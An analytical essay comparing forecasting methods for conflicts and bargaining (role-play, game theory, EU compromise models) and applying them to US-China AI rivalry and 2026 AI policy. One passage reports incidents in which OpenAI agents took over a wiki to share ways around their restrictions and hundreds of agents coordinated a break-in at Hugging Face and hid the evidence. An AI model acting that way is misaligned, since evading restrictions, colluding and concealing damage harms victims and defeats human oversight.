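In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared ways of forecasting decisions in six real conflicts. He gave people a short description of each conflict and a list of possible decisions. Game theorists and university students picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students played the people involved, negotiated with each other, and recorded what their group decided.

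Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. Their forecasts were right 37 per cent of the time. The students using their own judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, the role-playing groups 64 per cent, and a random choice would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

The game theorists outperformed the students only because of one case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84 per cent of the time on that case. J. Scott Armstrong pointed out that nobody in its role-play represented the other side, so it did not test strategic interaction. Without that case, the game theorists did no better than chance. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, though, because much of the role-play data came from his own earlier work.

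Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped the drug company and added three new conflicts. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
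| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of this happening. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the results. The typical guess favoured game theorists, with 50 per cent accuracy against 40 per cent for role-play.

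National governments made the decisions in only two of the cases. In the water dispute, six of eight game theorists and nine of ten role-playing groups were right, so the methods did about equally well. In the artists' protest, only one of 17 game theorists and four of 14 groups correctly predicted that the Dutch government would give in to the artists' demands. Two cases are too few to show how well either method forecasts government decisions.

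### What the commentators disputed

Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and their colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts from kinds that game theorists had already tried to predict, such as fights over a shared resource. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent, but the role-players' accuracy was 63 per cent.

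The game theorists may also have used little game theory. They spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students read their explanations and rated the use of game theory at 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Green concedes that he has no evidence that anyone built a formal model, though he wonders why they wouldn't have if it would have helped.

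His studies therefore measure the judgement of people trained in game theory. They give a government good reason to distrust a game theorist's quick reading of a crisis, but they provide little evidence about a model that took months to build. Game theorists with more experience did no better, nor did those who spent longer on a forecast.

*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) attributes to Bolton another objection, that designing a role-play itself takes game theory because someone has to decide who the players are and what they can do. That is a fair point about where the role-plays came from, but Green gave the game theorists the same roles, descriptions and options, so they also benefited from that work.

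Green drew up most of the lists of options after the conflicts were over, a limitation that affects every method. In an unfinished conflict, the eventual decision may be missing from the list. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to his critics that none of their concerns changed his conclusion in favour of role-playing.

The advantage seems to come from the interaction itself. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), imagining how each side saw a conflict did not help people predict decisions more accurately. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. Comparing a conflict with similar past cases also helped. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts who did this in a structured way were right 45 per cent of the time.

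A single role-play is still a poor guide, since it is wrong more than a third of the time. The most common result across all of Green's groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. Organisers of AI role-play exercises could likewise run one scenario with many groups and have each group choose from a fixed list of outcomes at the end.

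### A forecast from a weighted average

Green's forecasters chose between separate options, but many policy disputes are about degree. Suppose a government is writing a rule on AI, and 0 stands for no restriction and 100 for the strictest proposal. A forecaster estimates each party's preferred position, its power, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented:

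| | Power | Salience | Position | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | 50 | 0.6 | 70 | 30 |
| **Firms** | 30 | 0.9 | 20 | 27 |
| **Public** | 20 | 0.3 | 90 | 6 |

The forecast is the average position, weighted by power times salience:

sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience).

The weighted average here is (2,100 + 540 + 540)/63, or about 50. The firms have much less power than the government but nearly as much weight, because they care more. The public has a fifth of the power but only a tenth of the weight. A plain average of the three positions would be 60.

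The formula has a basis in game theory. John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems, separate from his equilibrium, that chooses the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. In a version that allows for unequal power, each gain carries an exponent equal to that party's power. Suppose an agreement at *x* gives a party a gain of

*G* − salience × (*x* − its position)²,

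where *G* is the benefit of reaching any agreement at all. If *G* is very large, maximising the product is almost the same as minimising the sum of power × salience × (*x* − position)², and the weighted average does exactly that. The formula therefore assumes that failure to agree would be very bad for everyone.

A procedural model starts from the formal rules instead. Suppose the AI rule needs the firms' consent, there is no rule at present, and the government makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Having no rule is 20 points from the firms' preferred position, so they will accept anything up to 40, which is also 20 points away. The government wants a stricter rule than that, so it proposes 40. The weighted average predicts that the firms will accept 50, even though they would prefer no rule to 50. They would accept it only if they expected something in return or feared what would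 happen without an agreement.

### Sixty-six European proposals

In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues tested models of both kinds on the same 162 disputed issues, from 66 proposals by the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws. Experts who had followed the negotiations placed the positions of the Commission, the European Parliament and each member state on a scale for every issue, and estimated how much each cared about it. The bargaining models generally measured power with an index of how often a member's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

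The researchers measured a model's error as the distance between its prediction and the actual outcome. If the invented AI rule ended up at 55, the weighted average would be off by about 5 points and the procedural model by 15.

The weighted average, which the book calls the compromise model, gave the best predictions. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the book's chapter interpreting the results, reports that models of formal procedure did worst as a group. Mixed models, which combine bargaining with procedure, did worse the more procedure they contained. Even a plain average of the positions often beat models based on much more elaborate theories.

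They explain this by how the EU works. Its members prefer unanimity even when the rules would let a majority win. Alliances also shift from one issue to the next, so a government that loses today may be a useful ally next month. Most of the procedural models treat each decision as a separate game, in which a government should take whatever it can get. In practice, a government that did so would find it harder to win support later.

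This is the same reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the results are evidence against models that treat a continuing relationship as a single round, not against game theory in general. But the weighted average doesn't show which mechanism produces the compromise, and Schneider and colleagues accept that it gives limited insight into causes.

The scoring method can also favour a model that predicts an average. On a yes-or-no issue, where the outcome is either 0 or 100, a model that always predicts 50 is useless and has an average error of 50 points. A model that picks the right side 70 per cent of the time has an average error of 30. But if the errors are squared, the useless model appears more accurate, with an average of 2,500 against 3,000. Some of the researchers worried that using squared distances could distort the ranking of models on issues with only a few possible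 outcomes, while others disagreed.

The sample is also limited to proposals that reached a final decision, so it leaves out those that the Commission withdrew or that governments were still arguing about. This makes the EU look more consensual than it is, and probably makes the compromise model look more accurate. Most of the laws were routine. Schneider and colleagues mention health warnings on tobacco and money for student exchanges, neither of which concerned a new technology.

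### Later arguments about the result

*Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a comment on an early set of these tests, asked whether the researchers had measured the variables equally well for each theory. A model can fail because its theory is wrong or because an interviewer's question didn't capture what the theory describes.

Using computer simulations, Junge and Koenig (2007) found that misjudging what the parties want damages predictions more than misunderstanding the procedure. In the AI example, placing the government at 50 instead of 70 would lower the weighted average from 50 to 41. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it finding out what each party wants.

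In 2014, Jonathan Slapin argued that errors in the data might explain why the compromise model had outperformed other models. *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* replied that his result depended on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences vary among EU decision-makers. When the simulated data resembled real preferences more closely, errors were unlikely to explain the compromise model's better performance.

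Procedural models may also have failed because their makers misjudged how bad it would be for the parties not to agree. On 35 disputed issues from another set of EU reforms, a procedural model that assumed failure would be bad for the parties predicted well, though it was more sensitive to errors in the data than the compromise model was. In the AI example, if the firms considered having no rule as bad as a rule at 60, they would accept any rule up to 60, and the procedural forecast would rise from 40 to 60.

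### Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, is the best-known forecaster to use game theory. He is not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's models start from the same information as the weighted average: who has a stake in a decision, what each party wants, how much it cares and how much power it has. A computer then works out who would pressure whom and who would give way. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, call his earlier version the challenge model. In it, parties change position because of deals and threats, but can abandon a deal when a better opportunity appears.

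He has claimed an accuracy of about 90 per cent, a figure that comes from an evaluation at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In an account published in 1995, the CIA analyst Stanley Feder reported that the agency's ordinary forecasts and the model's were both correct about 90 per cent of the time. The model's forecasts were more specific and matched the exact outcome about twice as often.

The model's extra precision is more impressive than its 90 per cent accuracy, which the ordinary analysts matched without a model. A crude rule might also have done nearly as well. If 85 of 100 governments left a policy unchanged, a forecaster who always predicted no change would be right 85 per cent of the time.

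Critics object that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made many of his forecasts for private clients or the government and never published them, so ten published successes could come from ten forecasts or from fifty. Some forecasts did appear in advance, including one in 1984 about who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini as leader of Iran, five years before Khomeini died. Outsiders have also found the model hard to examine. Jason Scholz, Greg Calbert and Glen Smith reconstructed it in 2011 from publications that spanned thirty years.

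Another problem is that the inputs come from experts on the country or issue, who may already have a good idea of the outcome, and their estimates of power and salience may reflect it. But experts can know what each party wants without knowing who will win. Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that experts who relied on their own judgement were little better than chance at predicting decisions, so a formula that combined their knowledge could still improve on their forecasts.

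A researcher can test what the model adds by giving the same inputs to a simpler one. When the EU project did this, the challenge model performed only slightly better than the procedural models and much worse than the weighted average. In a smaller test in 1994, it had performed about as well as its rivals. Schneider and colleagues attribute the earlier result to luck in a small sample, and suggest that a model built around threats does not suit the EU's everyday politics.

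In 2011, Bueno de Mesquita published a new model, which also lets each party learn about the others during bargaining. It beat its rivals in most of his tests on EU data, even though one important input took the same value in all but nine cases. It did best relative to them where politics was most competitive and coercive. Since outsiders can use the same data, this is better evidence than a private success rate. But the outcomes were already public and he designed the model after the earlier one failed, so forecasting undecided issues would be a harder test.

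### From tobacco labels to AI

A disputed clause in an EU law on AI would closely resemble the decisions in these tests, but a treaty between the United States and China would not. The two governments have no habit of unanimous agreement, and they can't count on trading favours across dozens of small issues every year. A government that believes it is winning a race may also be content with no agreement, which would violate the assumption behind the weighted average. Bueno de Mesquita's newer model may suit such a rivalry better, but the EU tests can't show its accuracy there.

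Companies and citizens are also hard to include in a forecast, because there is no voting rule from which to calculate their power. The EU tests counted only bodies with a formal say in the decision as parties, and accounted for lobbying only through its earlier effect on those bodies' positions. The invented AI example gives firms and the public power of their own, which a forecaster would have to guess. Raising the firms' power from 30 to 50 would lower the forecast from 50 to 44.

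The inputs are also less stable for a new technology. Governments had argued about tobacco for decades, so experts knew what each one wanted. Officials may not have a position on pausing automated AI research, for example, until the week they have to decide. Suppose an accident raises the public's salience in the example from 0.3 to 0.9 and moves the government's position from 70 to 90. The forecast rises from 50 to 65, so even a correct formula would have given the wrong forecast with the earlier numbers.

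A weighted average always lies between the parties' most extreme positions, so it can't predict a rule stricter than anyone had asked for, such as one a frightened government might impose after a disaster. It also has trouble with decisions that allow no compromise, such as whether to bomb a rival's data centre. A forecaster could treat any result above 50 as a yes, but a forecast based on 50.5 would be little better than a coin toss.

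A model can forecast a rule's content accurately without predicting whether the government will adopt it. The EU tests left out proposals that failed, so they could not measure how well the models predict adoption. If the invented AI rule has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the best single forecast is that there will be no rule.

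## Government action on AI since 2023 compared with the models

In 2023, governments began making policy specifically for the most advanced AI, so there is now a record to compare with the models. Few of the models give dated forecasts, but each implies something about how states, voters or companies will behave. A match with the record is good evidence for a model only if rival models predicted something different.

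Suppose an analyst thinks the United States and China are equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a coordination game with little trust. The analyst puts the probability that both governments speed up at 95 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 80 per cent in the coordination game. Seeing both speed up raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50 to 54 per cent. A verified agreement to slow down would be much more informative. If the analyst put its probability at 5 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 40 per cent in the coordination game, seeing one signed would cut the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50 to 11 per cent.

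Most events since 2023 resemble the acceleration in this example, because several models predict them about equally well.

### Two states that speed up and keep talking

Both governments speed up in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and in a coordination game with little trust. But only the coordination game gives each government a reason to find out whether the other would hold back.

China and the United States have both sped up AI development. The London think tank Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion, and that private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American one leaves out public money. Chatham House concludes that the competition has stalled talks on global AI governance. Roussel and colleagues cite critics of a moratorium from the American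 Enterprise Institute, who pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The two governments have also kept talking. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026, worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Talks fit a coordination game slightly better than a prisoner's dilemma. But governments give up very little by talking, and one that meant to race regardless might still hold talks to learn about its rival.

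The countries' positions in the race may matter as much as trust. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Such a refusal would resemble the Subversion world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader would pause but the laggard races. It would also fit deadlock, in which China prefers a race to any mutual limit. American negotiators could test which applies by offering terms that let China narrow the gap. If China still refused, being in second place was probably not the main obstacle.

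Root's single-round game predicts that the two countries will sabotage each other as well as race. American limits on chip sales to China, which began in 2022, are a mild form of sabotage, since they reduce American exports to slow a rival. The rest of the prediction is hard to check because a government that hacks a rival's data centre has little reason to announce it, and the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

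*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes two separate contests. The United States and China compete to be first in AI, while other countries decide which foreign suppliers to depend on and on what terms. Späth also observes that openly available models have consistently caught up with the most advanced models within months. If that continues, being first is a smaller advantage than many race models assume, even for the two leaders.

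### The Paris Call and its missing signers

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

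Models of a race between two states don't explain why both racing states refused to join the Call, though the refusal seems at first to support those models. The Call would not have slowed either state, and a state in these models has no reason to refuse a promise that changes nothing. Perhaps each government feared that a weak promise would lead to stricter ones, or did not want to endorse the idea of international rules.

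Secrecy is another possible reason. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will reject inspections that expose too much, and Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Secrecy could explain why China would reject a strict treaty, but it is a weaker explanation here because the phrase "where appropriate" would have let a signatory keep inspectors away from anything sensitive.

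The countries that signed gave up little, if Späth is right that they are not competing at the frontier. The split among companies is harder to explain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build competing models and face similar pressures, but only two of them signed, which a model with identical firms cannot account for.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His request is not a government decision, but its deadline allows a test of the models. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus tends to weaken agreements to what the most reluctant members will accept, and Barrett's treaty model likewise predicts that treaties with many members usually achieve little.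 If the United States and China instead accepted binding limits with independent oversight by late 2027, a simple prisoner's dilemma would be hard to defend as a model of their choices.

### Whether the danger looks larger than it did

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states prefer a pause once they think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising, pointing to experts, the public and governments.

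Their evidence from experts is a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For the public, they cite 2023 polls in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and 61 per cent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. For governments, they cite President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. Several countries then set up AI safety institutes.

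Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and each poll measured opinion only once, so the polls show that people were worried but not that worry was growing. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap between 43 and 73 per cent does not reliably measure the change, but it is large enough to suggest that concern rose.

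Government policy did not change in the same way. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Chatham House describes the European Union as shifting from safety towards competitiveness, and says that the new British government promised AI regulation but concentrated on attracting American investment. This weakens the part of Roussel and colleagues' argument that links public alarm to state policy. They treat the new institutes as a sign that governments saw more danger, but a government can fund a small institute and still race to develop AI.

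The model's case for a pause also depends on the value of winning. Polls about danger don't measure that value, and AI has become much more capable and profitable since 2023.

### Is restraint already rational?

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If restraint were the best choice whatever the rival did, at least one of the two governments should already have slowed down alone, and neither has. A continuing race is consistent with their claim if restraint is best only when the rival also holds back, because each government may lack assurance that the other will.

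In their follow-up article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. This supports the weaker reading, because verification would matter much less if each state wanted to hold back anyway. Wagman says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

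Chatham House is more pessimistic. It expects that durable governance of AI may come only in response to a crisis, when inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. Unlike a secret intelligence report, a crisis could make the danger common knowledge, because both governments would see it and each would know that the other had seen it. Restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model can depend on such common knowledge.

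Two incidents in 2026 offer a small test of cooperation between the US and China on AI. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German software wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hid the evidence. Neither incident involved a Chinese model or laboratory, so Washington could not treat them as Chinese attacks. That should have made cooperation easier than in RAND's crisis exercise, where players disagreed about whom to blame.

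The incidents added to pressure for regulation in the United States, but by December they had not led to a joint limit with China. Chatham House could fairly reply that they were too small. But unless the required size of a crisis is specified in advance, no number of crises without an agreement can disprove the theory. A useful version would include a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, and a period within which an agreement should follow.

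### One country, several policies

Models that treat a state as one player imply that its policies will be consistent with each other and will change mainly when its payoffs or information change. American policy in 2026 is hard to explain with such models.

A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it allowed to return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Fortune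 (2026) reported that officials acted on GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic, and that they were making such decisions with few rules and little transparency.

These events contradict the simplest picture of a racing state, which would help its leading companies release their best work. They also don't fit Chatham House's description of a government that wants to shield its industry from any regulation. But a government can restrict the release of a model without slowing the race, because export controls keep technology away from foreigners while the company can go on developing the next model. A single player determined to stay ahead of China might therefore have made the same decision as one that feared the model itself.

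In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models competing firms, a longer delay between building an AI system and deploying it makes restraint harder, because rivals can't see what a company has. A policy that delays releases without restricting development could therefore make restraint harder, even if officials meant it as a safety measure.

President Trump's public statements on AI varied over the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) that he had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Three weeks later he set up an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's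 *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

An analyst who inferred payoffs from these speeches would have chosen a different game almost every month. The "hoax" remark implies that the shared danger is close to zero, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. The remark about guardrails implies that the government might hold back if its rival did. The November statements may be less contradictory than they look, since a president can accept some limits at home while rejecting international rules. But the Cold War records showed that public statements are weak evidence of a government's preferences, and they are weaker still when they change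 this quickly.

Other American officials have pursued their own aims. Chatham House notes that Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI. In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" and asked the laboratories to coordinate on slowing down (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A two-level game can represent this conflict better than a table with one row for the United States, but it would need payoffs for Congress, the states and several federal departments.

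### Voters who want AI to slow down

If politicians respond mainly to voters, restrictions that most voters support should pass with votes from both parties. If they respond mainly to industry, restrictions should stall or target practices that matter little to large companies.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

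Congress had passed none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December, according to Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in strictness:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
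- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

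Politicians can ignore opinions that don't change votes, as Callander argues, and the polls measure only what people think. The gap between the polls and the law therefore supports the models in which industry wins less than it seems to. Pollsters could test this better by asking voters whether they would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred because of that candidate's position on AI.

Ordinary delay explains the record about as well. Public alarm surged only in September, and one of the three proposals is still a draft. Most bills in Congress never become law, and a forecaster who knew only that would also have predicted no new statute by December.

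The European Union has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, but has postponed part of it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, and that ban has started to apply (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

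This combination fits the theory of electoral accountability quite well. Voters can easily picture the victims of a nudification app, and few large companies depend on selling one. The postponed duties cover uses such as hiring and lending, where the harm is harder to see and many businesses would have to pay for compliance. Chatham House attributes the European retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and concern about growth. It cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Lobbying may have caused the delay, but companies also lobby more when a law is about to affect them, so the rise in spending is not proof that it did.

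Neither change provides much evidence about a race to superintelligence, because the European Union has few frontier developers and the postponed duties were not designed to slow them.

Public opinion also varies between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If governments even partly share their publics' views, models that give two rival states the same estimate of the danger are wrong in an important way.

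### Companies that ask to slow down

In a prisoner's dilemma between firms, each firm wants the others to slow down but won't slow down first, so all may ask for common rules. In the middle range of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms could also slow down without a government if each expected the others to. A firm that only wanted protection from competition would ask for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

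On 28 July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the first large joint appeal of 2026. The statement said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was similarly conditional, saying that OpenAI believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

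A launch-day copy of the signatories by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* calls them computer scientists, but they also include recruiters, designers and sales staff. They signed as employees, so the list shows wide support inside these companies but does not commit them to anything.

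The signatories also did not agree on what pacing should mean. The Decoder quotes a Google researcher who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather have the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervenes.

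Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories as accepting that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. That fits the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, but it also fits a coordination game, where a laboratory would slow down only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more direct appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This resembles the moving safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but it is not independent support for the model, because that paper was published twelve days later and cites his essay.

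Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This access would make it harder for either company to hide its progress but would not by itself slow development.

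OpenAI had already gone further in August, when it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no rational player would slow down alone. But OpenAI may have feared liability, or the kind of intervention that Anthropic had faced in June, and either would change its payoffs. The delay was also short, since people were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn.

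Financial incentives work in the opposite direction. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) called the offering the largest on record.

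Critics saw the September essay as a bid for market power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Some of the company's requests would restrict its competitors. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. She also asked for a national law that required testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, which would restrict Anthropic too. In an earlier essay, Amodei had asked for binding regulation modelled on the American aviation regulator. These requests are therefore consistent with both fear of a disaster and a desire for fewer rivals.

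Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China and other adversaries by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. He argued that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". In Abraham and colleagues' terms, a small slowdown would only slightly reduce a country's chance of being first. This is plausible for a country with a comfortable lead, but in the models of close races even a small loss of speed can decide the winner.

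### How far a country can slow down alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that the risk of disaster from building AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models. This is a fair criticism of Roussel and colleagues' model, where any state that races accepts the same 15 per cent risk, but less so of models in which developers choose their level of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

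The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the essay relied too little on an agreement with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume its research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

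Much of their disagreement is about how long the United States' lead is and how much extra time safety research needs. Suppose the lead is nine months. If safety research needs an extra six months, American companies can slow down together and still finish first. If it needs five years, they can't, and the problem becomes a game between states. Models of competing firms would fit the first case but not the second. None of the events of 2026 shows how long safety research needs.

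Lifland's proposal would also produce unusually good evidence about which game the United States and China are in. If China responded to a visible American pause by slowing down, the two countries would probably be in a coordination game. If it sped up, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock or chicken. The United States would have to risk its lead to find out, so a government is unlikely to run this test just for the evidence.

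### Observations that would separate the models

Several explanations fit each of the main events, but they imply different things about what should happen next.

| Event | Explanations that fit | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China speed up without a joint limit | Prisoner's dilemma; coordination game with little trust; deadlock | How each responds to an offer of limits that it can verify |
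| Neither signs the Paris Call | Opposition to any limit; fear of exposing secrets; fear of stricter rules later | Whether either would sign a version with incident alerts but no outside testing |
| The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Keeping technology from a rival; fear of the models themselves | Whether officials also restrict training, internal use and sales to Americans |
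| Congress passes no law although most voters want AI to slow down | Few people vote on AI; industry pressure; ordinary delay | Whether candidates lose votes over AI, and whether the bills move once they do |
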